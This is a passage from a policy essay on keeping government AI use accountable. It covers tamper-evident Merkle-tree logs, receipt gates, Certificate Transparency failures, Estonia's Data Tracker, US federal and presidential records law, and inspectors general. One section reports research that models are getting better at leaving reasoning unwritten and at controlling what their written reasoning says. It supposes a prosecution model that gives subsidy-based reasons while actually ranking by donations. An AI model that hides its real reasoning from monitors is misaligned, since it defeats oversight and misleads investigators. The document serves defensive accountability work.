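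The laws affect what the government does despite the lack of prosecutions. When Congress fails to fund the government, agencies send hundreds of thousands of employees home, largely because the Antideficiency Act prohibits most of them from working. Military lawyers plan domestic operations to comply with the Posse Comitatus Act. Courts can also apply that act without a criminal case. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled in a lawsuit by California that the government had violated the act by using troops for law enforcement in Los Angeles. The government appealed.

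The Posse Comitatus Act also has an exception that an AI statute should probably not copy. The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops to suppress a rebellion or enforce federal law in certain circumstances, and the president is the first to judge whether those circumstances exist. An AI prohibition with a similar exception would stop applying in the kind of crisis where one person's control of government AI is most dangerous. If Congress wanted an emergency procedure, it could make each approval expire after a few days unless both chambers passed a law to extend it.

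Violations of the Antideficiency Act are easier to detect than violations of O'Keefe's prohibition would be. An agency that overspends leaves evidence in its accounts, and Treasury staff, auditors and unpaid contractors may notice. An official who uses an approved AI system for a forbidden purpose may leave evidence only in the AI activity record, which that official may be able to edit.

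## Logs that reveal any later alteration

An official who has misused a government AI system has a reason to edit its record, and the agency's administrators may be able to do so in minutes. A tamper-evident log allows anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint of the log to detect that somebody has since changed or deleted an entry, although it doesn't prevent the edit. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries, so even people who aren't allowed to read them can keep a copy of it.

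### What the record must hold

The AI activity record has to cover every way an official could have directed the system. For the prosecution system in the earlier example, it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it should contain | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person giving the order, confirmed by a personal security key | An order sent from a colleague's account |
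| Standing instructions | The full text, and the author and time of every change | A new line giving priority to groups with foreign donors |
| Model version | A hash of the model's weights | A retrained model that replaced the approved one |
| Orders | The exact wording and any attached files | A search for charges against forty named people |
| Data consulted | Every query and its results, including the people passed over | Donor records from only one party |
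| Tool actions | Each subpoena drafted or account frozen | A freeze that nobody approved |
| Approvals and overrides | Who consented, who refused and who bypassed a refusal | Ten attempts to get one request approved |

The software around the model should write the log entries. If the model wrote them, an official could instruct it to leave some out. The databases and tools the model uses should also keep their own lists of the requests they receive, so that an investigator can compare them with the log.

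Even a complete log may identify the wrong person. If a department head tells an aide to type an order, the log will identify the aide. Investigators would know whom to question, but they would need the aide's testimony to trace the order to the department head.

### From a hash to a tree

A cryptographic hash acts as an entry's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns text of any length into 32 bytes, and no publicly known method can find a second text that gives the same 32 bytes. But hashing each entry separately would offer little protection, because an official who can edit an entry can also replace its hash.

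A hash chain makes it harder to alter a log unnoticed, because each entry includes the hash of the one before. If an official edits entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 401, so the official has to recompute every later hash as well, which a computer can do quickly. The rewritten chain would look intact, and only someone who had saved the original chain's last hash could detect the edit.

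Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an early order belongs to a chain of a million entries, an investigator may need nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. Software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single root hash remains. The log's operator signs the root along with the time and the number of entries, producing a signed tree head. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this design for a public log of website certificates but notes that such a log could hold any kind of data.

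### Four entries, one of them altered

Suppose a log has four entries. The first records an official signing in, the second a standing instruction to rank companies by the size of their subsidy claims, the third an order to search for offences by opposition donors, and the fourth the drafting of forty subpoenas.

Real hashes are too long to work with by hand, so this example gives the four entries the two-digit hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31. The combined hash of a pair is the last two digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right. The first pair gives 36 + 329 = 365, which is shortened to 65. The second pair gives 72, and combining 65 with 72 gives a root of 99.

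The official later rewrites the third entry as an ordinary search for subsidy fraud, which changes its hash from 85 to 20.

| | Original log | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry hashes | 12, 47, 85, 31 | 12, 47, 20, 31 |
| Pair hashes | 65, 72 | 65, 77 |
| Root | 99 | 34 |

An inspector who saved the signed root of 99 now knows that somebody has altered the log. With this toy function, the official could probably find a harmless wording that also hashes to 85 in about a hundred attempts. With SHA-256, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

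The inspector can also use an inclusion proof to check one entry without reading the others. For the original third entry, the operator supplies the hashes 31 and 65. The inspector hashes the entry to get 85, combines 85 with 31 to get 72, and combines 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the signed root.

Doubling the log adds one hash to this proof. The proof needs 20 hashes for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and 30 hashes for a log of about a billion. An agency that made a million AI requests a month, each with 100 recorded steps, would reach a billion entries in ten months, and a proof would still be smaller than a kilobyte.

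A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. In this example, the inspector saved the root, 65, when the log had only two entries. The operator now supplies 72, the hash of the two new entries. The inspector combines 65 and 72 and gets 99, which matches the longer log's root, so the first two entries have not changed. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes.

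### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one with the order against the donors and one without it, and show the inspector only the second. Each would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat their auditing methods by showing different versions of a log to different people, and they leave the solution to other work.

One remedy is to send every new tree head to several outside witnesses. Each witness checks that the new head is consistent with the last one it saw, signs it and keeps a copy. Investigators accept a head only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. For two conflicting heads to pass, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one corrupt witness could be enough, while under a 4-of-5 rule it would take three. But the stricter rule would stall the log whenever two witnesses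 were offline.

The witnesses might be an inspector general, a congressional office, a court clerk, a university and a newspaper. They would need no security clearance because they would hold only hashes and signatures. As with approvers, a single official must not be able to appoint or dismiss most of them.

### Orders that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to its entries, but it can't reveal that an official gave an order without logging it, because every hash will still match. The system therefore needs a gate that blocks any order without a signed receipt from the log.

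The official's software would first send the order to the log. The log's operator would add it, obtain the witnesses' signatures on a new tree head, and return a receipt containing the order's hash. As with approvals, the gate would run the order only if the signatures were valid and the order matched the hash.

An ordinary program can't enforce this rule for long, since whoever administers the computers can remove the program. A stronger design keeps the model's weights encrypted. When the machine starts, its processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A separate server releases the key to the weights only if that hash belongs to the approved gate program. Some AI chips already support this kind of check, called remote attestation. But researchers with physical access to a machine have broken similar protections, and an agency has physical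 access to its own machines. Someone outside the agency would have to host the machines or inspect them regularly.

Locked hardware also can't stop someone from downloading a publicly available model and running it elsewhere, so databases and tools should require receipts too. If the tax database rejected queries without a receipt, and banks rejected account freezes without one, an official could still run a hidden model but would struggle to give it new tax files or act on its results. The official could still use data that someone had already copied out of the database.

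The log should not be run by the agency of the official who directs the AI, because that official could order staff to sign a receipt for an entry and then discard the entry. Two separate bodies could each keep a log, and the gate could require receipts from both. One of those bodies could be the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

A strict gate stops all work when the logs fail, and an official who could bypass the gate during an outage would have a reason to cause one. An emergency procedure could let the hardware store a small number of orders, perhaps an hour's worth, in sealed memory and then shut down until it had sent them to the logs.

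### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already use a receipt gate on an enormous scale, rejecting website certificates that lack a receipt from a public log. A website proves its identity with its certificate, which is issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 someone used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the connections of people in Iran. The certificate came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority whose systems had been breached. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, DigiNotar had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but it did not have records of all of them, so the full number may never be known.

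Certificate Transparency, the system that followed, puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs. The logs took in 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many individual logs hold more than two billion certificates, and that five organizations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. A log of every federal AI order would be smaller than these logs, but one that also recorded every query and tool action might not be.

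Certificate Transparency logs fail fairly often. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it. This could happen because a receipt is only the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Ayer recommends that logs issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a new tree head. The delay between receipt and entry matters more for government AI because there may be no other copy of an official's order, whereas a website still has its certificate if the log loses the entry.

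In June 2021 a single wrong bit ruined a log called Yeti 2022 (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). Ayer's monitoring service calculated the root for the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different answer from the one the operator had signed. He traced the mismatch to one entry and found that flipping one bit of its hash reproduced the signed root. The operator couldn't correct the log without contradicting the root it had signed, so it stopped adding entries. Web users noticed nothing, largely because websites' certificates also had receipts from other logs.

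The Yeti log shows that an outside monitor can catch a very small change among 65 million entries. But investigators can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was a hardware fault or a cover-up, so an official caught altering a government log could blame the hardware. Ayer could identify the cause in Yeti because he had the entries themselves. Investigators of a government log would also need a separate copy of its contents, which could stay encrypted until they had reason to open it.

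Someone who stole a log's signing key could forge receipts for entries the log had never received. DigiCert (2020) deactivated one of its certificate logs after finding that attackers might have obtained its signing key, though the company did not believe that anyone had misused it. This risk is a good reason for a gate to require receipts from separate operators with separate keys.

Someone also has to check the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public directory service. Fina logged all twelve, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs a service that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates of this type, and there were too many certificates for staff to review them all by hand. Outsiders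 noticed in September 2025, and Cloudflare initially mishandled two of their reports. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses its directory service doesn't require log receipts, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the log.

### Estonia's records and Data Tracker

Certificate logs are public, and every website owner has a reason to search them for their site's name. The target of a secret investigation can't make that kind of check, but Estonia lets its citizens make a similar one on ordinary government records.

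Estonia has protected some government registries with linked hashes since 2012, using technology from the company Guardtime. The system gathers hashes from many users into a tree every second, and Guardtime periodically prints a summary hash in newspapers. Anyone who rewrote an old record would also have to change the printed copies to hide the change.

A separate service, the Data Tracker, shows citizens how the government has used their data. According to Bennett School (2020), they sign in to the main government website and see the uses in one place, without needing to know how the government is organized. Anyone who finds a suspicious entry can complain to the data protection inspectorate. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, argues that the service also discourages officials from looking at people's data without a good reason, which is plausible but hard to measure.

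The tracker has exposed widespread unlawful use. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes automatic queries that left people with entries they couldn't explain, such as doctors opening their files when they had no recent appointment. Hundreds of companies and institutions had this kind of access, through thousands of accounts. A person who illegally passed on the same data could be fined €1,200, and a company €32,000.

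These queries came through accounts authorized to use the databases, so no hash would have flagged them. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Database access management* (2023) found that only authorized people could reach the data in the audited databases, but that in two of them those people had broader access than they should have.

The tracker can also omit queries. According to the state Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page, each database's owner must build its own connection to the service. If an owner has not done so, or the connection fails to report a query, citizens won't see that their data was queried. Linked hashes protect the records a registry has stored, but they don't force the registry to report who read them.

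A similar service for government AI would help people spot individual misuse, such as a neighbour at the tax office looking at their file. It would be less useful for detecting a biased ranking, because each of the 100,000 people in the prosecution example might see the same entry showing that a fraud-detection system had read their records.

### Logs of secret work

An intelligence agency can publish the tree heads of a classified log without revealing the orders recorded in it. Its software would encrypt each entry, adding fresh random data, and then hash the encrypted version. Without the random data, an outsider who suspected an order to search a particular senator's messages could guess its wording, hash it, and look for a match.

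A tree head also includes the number of entries. If a military log grew by 2,000 entries on most days and by 40,000 on one evening, a foreign government might guess that an attack was coming. The agency could hide such jumps by publishing heads only once a week and adding dummy entries so that the log grows by the same number each week. Witnesses with security clearances would have to receive each new head immediately, or an official would have up to a week to rewrite the log.

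If the agency released an entry after, say, ten years, anyone could check it against the tree head from the week of the order and confirm that nobody had rewritten it since. If the software had hashed each field separately, the agency could release the order and the name of the official who gave it while withholding an informant's name.

An official could still try to destroy the keys to the sealed entries. That would leave proof that the entries had existed but no way to read them. Secret sharing can reduce this risk if several offices hold shares of the key and the directing official holds none. Copies of the encrypted entries would also have to be stored in several places, and a legal duty to keep them would make destroying them an offence in itself.

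### The model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an activity record can include this text. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much more auditable than people because they "think out loud" and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. The records are the stronger argument, because software outside the model can log which files it opened and which subpoenas it drafted, whereas the model writes the reasoning and may leave out whatever determined the result.

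In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models it tests before release. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more without writing out their steps, and that some later training makes models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch bad behaviour, but the researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

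The prosecution system might therefore explain every recommendation by the size of a company's subsidy claim while ranking companies partly by their owners' political donations. An investigator could test for this by rerunning the recorded version of the model with the same instructions and files, changing only the party that received the donations. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the investigator would repeat each test many times. If the scores consistently fell when the donations went to the governing party, that would be evidence of bias, whatever the model's written explanation. The test is possible only if the log identifies the exact model and inputs, and somebody has kept both.

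Written reasoning would still give investigators leads. A note that a company's owner "donates to the opposition" would be a good reason to run the test, though investigators shouldn't skip it just because they find no such note.

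## Which AI records the law makes agencies keep

An investigator can rerun a model only if someone kept a record of it. American law on government records is decades older than AI chatbots, and it protects information largely according to how officials use it. This works fairly well for letters and reports but less well for AI, because an official can use a system's answer for years after the instruction that produced it has disappeared.

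### The Federal Records Act

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and preserve records that adequately document their policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions. An agency must therefore record an important decision even if nobody would otherwise have written it down.

A federal record is recorded information, in any format, that meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or while doing public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", because it is evidence of what the government did or contains valuable information. A prompt that an official types at work easily meets the first condition, so most disputes about whether AI material is a record will concern the second.

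An agency can destroy a federal record only under a records schedule, a rule approved by the National Archives that sets how long agencies must keep each type of record. General schedules cover types that most agencies have, such as routine emails and contracts. An agency needs its own schedule for any other type, and it must keep those records until it has one.

### The August 2026 memorandum

On 21 August 2026 the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but prompts, answers and logs can become records if, for example, an agency relies on them in a decision, uses them for official business, circulates them or brings them into its own systems.

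In an example from the National Archives, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and keeps the history in case she needs it. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. The questions and answers are probably not records, which is sensible, since agencies have never had to keep every rough note. A meeting summary that staff circulate probably is a record, as is a prompt that the agency saves in its own system and uses officially.

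The rule for audit trails is harder to defend. An audit trail is a platform's log of queries and results, so it could hold much of the AI activity record. An agency can keep audit trails for all its employees without the trails becoming federal records. A trail becomes a federal record if, for example, the security department suspects an employee of misusing the platform and captures that person's trail to investigate. Until then the agency may delete the trail, even though it may be the only evidence that would have raised suspicion. Some platforms also let individual users switch the trail off.

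Material that stays with a vendor has even less protection. When a company such as OpenAI passively stores AI-generated information, the agency has not necessarily "received" it until someone downloads it or captures it for official use. The vendor may not keep it for long. OpenAI usually kept the output of paying customers' software for no more than 30 days until a court ordered it to keep more, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in June 2025.

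Even if something is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it quickly. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need in order to meet financial or legal obligations. Staff can destroy it when they no longer need it. Staff use an intermediary record to create a later record, and can destroy it as soon as the later one exists.

Training data has stronger protection than prompts. The National Archives says that copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be federal records, and no general schedule covers collections of data kept only for training. If an official retrained a model on cases chosen to make one party's donors look guilty, the agency could not lawfully destroy that collection until a schedule for it was approved.

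Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding which of its AI materials are records, though it can ask the National Archives for advice. In practice, the person using an AI chat tool is often the first to decide whether a chat is a record, when they close it.

### A ranking with no surviving order

Suppose a Justice Department official opens a commercial AI platform, switches off the audit trail, and uploads the file of 100,000 violations from the earlier example. The official tells the system to put opposition donors first, copies the top 1,000 names into an email to prosecutors headed "Priority cases", and closes the chat without saving it.

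| Item | Status on a narrow reading of the memorandum | What probably happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Email listing 1,000 names | Federal record | The department keeps it for as long as the schedule for such emails requires |
| Original file of violations | Federal record | It stays in the department's database |
| Order to put donors first | Not a record, because nobody saved it in a department system | It disappears with the chat |
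| Full ranking, including the people passed over | Not a record, or an intermediary one | It disappears with the chat |
| Vendor's copy of the chat | Not "received" by the department | The vendor deletes it, immediately under a zero-retention contract |
| The commercial model | Not a record | The vendor eventually replaces it |

An investigator could compare the email with the original file and find that the email named far too many donors. That would be evidence of bias, but it would not show whether the official had asked for the bias or the model had introduced it. The missing order would not look suspicious, because honest officials also copy a chatbot's answer and close the window.

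A closer reading would require the department to keep both the order and the full ranking. The official typed the order while doing official work, so the department "made" it, regardless of what it later received from the vendor. Prosecutors then relied on the ranking to decide whom to charge. Material can be appropriate for preservation even if no existing policy covers it. Agencies' policies must let Congress scrutinize their work and must also protect the rights of people affected by it.

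An example from the National Archives supports this reading. An agency might require staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, because the agency may have to describe the search in a sworn statement. A prompt used to select criminal defendants is at least as important to keep.

The exception for intermediary records should not apply, because the general schedule that creates it excludes records needed as evidence of decision-making. The memorandum's short summary omits this condition. But a records officer can enforce it only while the chat still exists, and in this example only the official knows about the chat.

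### The Presidential Records Act

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 would apply instead if a White House aide gave the same order. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon fought to control his tapes, and it covers the president, the vice president and their closest staff. It makes their official records the property of the United States and requires the president to document official decisions and preserve the records.

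The president controls these records while in office. Before destroying any that no longer have value, the president must get the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. The Archivist can notify Congress, which starts a 60-day wait, but the president can still destroy the records after that. The public can request most records five years after the president leaves office, though the president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years. If a White House aide used AI to rank political opponents in January 2027, the public might have to wait until 2034 to request the record, or until 2041 if the president restricted it.

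A 2014 amendment requires White House staff who send official messages from a personal account to copy an official account or forward the messages to one within 20 days. The amendment defines messages as communications between individuals, so it may not cover a conversation with a chatbot, though the general duty to document decisions probably does.

The administration now disputes the whole Presidential Records Act. *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act*, an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dated 1 April 2026, concludes that the Act exceeds Congress's powers and intrudes on the president's independence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, the executive branch by custom treats the office's opinions as binding.

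The next day, the White House counsel told staff to preserve most work materials anyway, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained information found nowhere else. He encouraged staff to write up any such information in an email or memo. On 20 May, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates pointed out that a text would no longer be unique once someone had written it up, so almost no texts would survive. An agency that keeps an AI system's answer but discards the prompt loses evidence in much the same way.

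Bates found that the Act is probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to follow it from 26 May. The order covers the National Security Council and senior aides, but not the president or vice president (CBS News). The administration told the court that it was complying (Foretek, 2026, *White House Says It's Following Presidential Records Law*), but it also appealed. At a hearing on 16 October, appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's authority over these papers would end (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). No ruling had appeared by early December.

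Even if the order stands, staff would have a duty to preserve instructions that a president typed to a chatbot on a personal phone only if the president passed them on. The government conceded to Bates that records the president creates on a personal device would typically have historical value, and that White House systems would not save them automatically.

### Who can go to court

The Federal Records Act requires the head of an agency to tell the Archivist when someone unlawfully destroys or removes federal records, or threatens to. The agency head and the Archivist can ask the Attorney General, who like them works for the president, to sue to recover the records. If the agency head does nothing or took part, the Archivist must make this request and notify Congress.

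Private citizens can do much less to recover records removed from an agency. As secretary of state, Henry Kissinger had transcripts of his telephone calls moved to a private estate and then gave them to the Library of Congress under an agreement that restricted access. Journalists sued for them, and in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Records Act gave private citizens no right to sue for the return of records. It also held that an agency does not "withhold" documents under the Freedom of Information Act if they left its possession before anyone asked for them.

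In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington later allowed two narrower kinds of lawsuit. Private plaintiffs could challenge an agency's record-keeping rules as inadequate, and they could ask a judge to order officials to refer a violation to the Attorney General. They could not sue directly to stop employees from destroying records in breach of adequate rules. An advocacy group could challenge a policy that AI prompts are never records, for example, but could not sue to stop one official from deleting a chat.

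Before *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), White House staff had been told to print important emails and that they could then delete the electronic versions. The court held that printouts were not enough, because they could omit who had sent or received a message and when. By the same reasoning, a list of names pasted into an email is an incomplete record of an AI ranking if it leaves out the order. The court also held that judges can review guidelines on what counts as a presidential record, so the White House cannot hide an agency's records from the public by labelling them presidential.

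A 2025 lawsuit tested these rules on disappearing messages. The watchdog group American Oversight sued five senior officials who had reportedly used Signal for official business, with some messages set to delete themselves. In June, Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to notify the acting Archivist of any messages still at risk, but did not order the government to recover messages already lost (Moore, 2025, *Federal judge declines to order Trump officials to recover deleted Signal messages*). Law & Crime quoted his finding that the group had not shown that the agencies' record-keeping programs were inadequate.

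The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who as secretary of state was also one of the five officials. The law had relied on one official to report a violation to another, but Rubio held both positions. According to American Oversight's *Court Orders Rubio to Refer Signalgate Record Violations to Attorney General Bondi*, the judge ordered him to ask the Attorney General to act and to tell Congress when he had done so.

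Willfully destroying a record filed in a public office is also a federal crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, but an unsaved chat may not count as filed. Prosecutors would also have to learn that the chat had existed.

### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records. It does not cover the president's immediate staff, and agencies can withhold classified information, many law enforcement files and some internal advice. Agencies don't have to recreate an AI prompt that nobody saved.

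The Freedom of Information Act can sometimes cover material that is not a federal record, because courts mostly consider whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it. An audit trail in an agency's system might qualify. Agencies' rules generally forbid destroying material while a request for it is pending, so a request could preserve a trail that the agency would otherwise delete, but the requester would have to guess that the trail was worth requesting before it was deleted.

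In January 2025 someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department withheld it (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). A journalist did obtain conversations that Kyle had held as a minister, but the department treated many others as private. That spring it refused a much broader request for its staff's chatbot records (*FOI2025-00257*, 2025).

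American researchers have had more success with state and local governments. *GovChat*, an academic study, used public records requests to collect 3,216 chatbot conversations from 15 jurisdictions in five states. It also counted 53 federal agencies that had deployed chatbots, but collected no logs from them. Such requests can show how officials ordinarily use AI, but they are unlikely to expose someone who turned off the log before giving an abusive order.

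### Making AI logs federal records by statute

Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. In the Justice Department example, the order to put donors first would become a federal record as soon as the official gave it. The official could not lawfully switch off the log, and a vendor's copy would also be a federal record if the statute covered it. Because agencies might otherwise treat the logs as transitory, Congress could also set a minimum retention period, such as ten years, which is longer than two presidential terms.

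Agencies could probably afford to store logs of all their AI use, although volume is the most obvious objection to keeping them. An official put the number of AI users across government at more than 3.4 million in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each user sent ten prompts on each of 250 working days, they would produce 8.5 billion exchanges a year. At 10 kilobytes each, those exchanges would take up 85 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. If every exchange also involved 100 recorded steps of 10 kilobytes each, a year's logs would take up about 8,500 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $2 million a year.

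Agencies can therefore afford to store the logs, but not to pay staff to read them. To answer a broad public request, staff would have to remove private and classified details from thousands of conversations. Congress could let agencies keep the logs without having to process every request for them, which would give investigators better evidence but reduce public access.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because a complete log of the prosecution system would duplicate tax and bank records on 100,000 people, and a ten-year rule would make the agency keep the copies long after it had any other use for them. The log could instead store a hash of each file and a pointer to the original database. That would reduce the copying, but the database would have to keep old versions, because an investigator needs the data as it stood when the system ran.

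Officials might also ask AI fewer honest questions. A civil servant who wants the best case against a minister's policy may not ask for it if the request will stay on file for a decade. The administration makes a similar argument about advice to the president, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Bates was unpersuaded, partly because those records stay closed for years and presidents had complied for almost half a century. His reasoning only partly applies to AI logs, which would capture earlier, rougher thoughts than most presidential papers do.

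Some officials would switch to chatbots on their own phones, much as others moved to Signal. Those chatbots still couldn't open tax files if the databases required a receipt showing that each request had been logged.

Foreign spies could use a central store of logs to learn what the government was investigating and which systems it trusted. Agencies could encrypt the logs and keep those of national security systems on classified networks. Making a log a federal record does not make it public, since agencies already keep classified federal records.

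Most of these drawbacks shrink if the statute covers only systems that can take or recommend high-stakes actions. An order to rank people for prosecution is much closer to a decision than to a rough note, so there is less reason to keep it private. The existing rules could continue to cover a chatbot that helps staff draft speeches. Forethought accepts that some rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and favours safeguards that sacrifice little capability. A narrow logging rule would probably qualify, though it would give officials a reason to do sensitive work on the general chatbot.

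A statute would also need better enforcement than the Federal Records Act has. Congress could let private groups sue to stop the destruction of AI logs, which *Armstrong v. Bush* does not allow. Because a lawsuit cannot recover a destroyed log, the statute should also require the system to send a copy of its logs outside the agency as it runs.

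## Inspectors general as readers of AI records

An agency's inspector general could receive that copy of the AI records. Inspectors general can hold the clearances needed to read their agency's secrets, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Whether they could catch an official misusing AI depends on which records they can demand and how easily the president can replace an inspector general.

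### What an inspector general can demand

Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president must choose inspectors general for their integrity and ability, without regard to party and subject to Senate confirmation. In some smaller agencies, the agency head appoints them instead. An inspector general works under the agency head's general supervision, but the head normally can't stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena.

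Inspectors general have a right to timely access to all materials available to the agency that relate to its programs. Under the U.S. Code, only a statute that expressly mentions inspectors general can limit this right. The material doesn't have to be a federal record, so if the Justice Department in the earlier example still had an audit trail from its AI platform, the inspector general could demand it, even though the department could lawfully have deleted it already.

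Inspectors general can also subpoena companies, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. In the case of the biased ranking, these powers would reach some of the evidence but not all of it:

| Evidence | What the inspector general could do now |
|---|---|
| Audit trail on the department's systems | Demand it, if nobody has deleted it |
| Standing instructions stored by the department | Demand them, with any old versions the department kept |
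| The vendor's copy of the chat | Subpoena the vendor, which would have nothing to produce under a zero-retention contract |
| The vendor's account and billing data | Subpoena them to learn who used the system and how much |
| Another agency's log of queries from the system | Ask that agency, which can refuse if its own rules restrict disclosure |

An inspector general who obtained the list of 1,000 names could compare it with public records of political donations. Agencies often have to follow special privacy procedures before matching databases, but the Act exempts inspectors general from them.

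Inspectors general can't subpoena a federal agency. If staff refuse to hand over a log, the inspector general must report the refusal to the agency's head, who may have ordered it. Congress would normally learn of it from the inspector general's half-yearly report, which must describe any attempt to obstruct the office. Under the timetable in the U.S. Code, Congress might not hear of a 1 October refusal until 30 May.

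An inspector general can reach Congress faster with a seven-day letter. On discovering a particularly serious or flagrant abuse, the inspector general must immediately report it to the agency's head, who has seven days to send the report to Congress with any comments. But if the Attorney General were the official directing the AI, he or she would have a week's warning before Congress heard anything.

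### Inquiries that a department head can block

Four departments have exceptions to the rule that a department's head can't stop an inspector general's inquiry. The secretary of defense can block an inquiry that requires access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other matters, if the secretary decides that blocking it is necessary for national security. The U.S. Code gives the treasury secretary a similar power, and its *Special Provisions Concerning the Department of Homeland Security* put that department's inspector general under the secretary's authority for the most sensitive matters.

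Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General's power covers inquiries that need information about ongoing civil or criminal investigations. Every case the prosecution system recommended could become an ongoing investigation, so the power might cover most of the system's log. These four departments would also run many of the AI systems that could do the most harm.

If the secretary of defense blocks the Pentagon's inspector general, the U.S. Code requires the inspector general to tell congressional committees within 30 days and gives the secretary another 30 days to explain. Congress might therefore wait two months for the reasons, and a domestic military operation could be over by then.

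Classification alone doesn't take away an inspector general's right of access, but it limits what the inspector general can publish. It also makes the AI harder to understand. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks for a model that even its designers can't fully explain, used inside a program that outsiders can't see. A security clearance gets an inspector general into the program, but finding out why the model ranked one person above another takes engineers and repeated tests.

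### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025. The law requires the president to give Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing an inspector general (Congressional Research Service, 2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House dismissed the 17 by a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, wrote to the president that Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons.

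Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and that losing a month in office was not irreparable harm. She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case about removing officials. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The docket showed no appeal as of 22 July.

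A president who obeys the notice rule can still dismiss an inspector general, but the inspector general has 30 days to finish a report or give evidence to Congress. An inspector general who loses network access on the day of the dismissal can't do either. The ruling suggests that courts may not restore those 30 days, even when the president has plainly broken the rule.

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the president had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. He had also replaced the acting heads of three offices, including one at the Education Department who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation. According to CBPP (2025), a budget research group, he reportedly removed the Federal Housing Finance Agency's acting inspector general in November 2025 in retaliation for trying to provide information. The White House called the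 inspectors general dismissed in January "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

### Vacancies and shrinking offices

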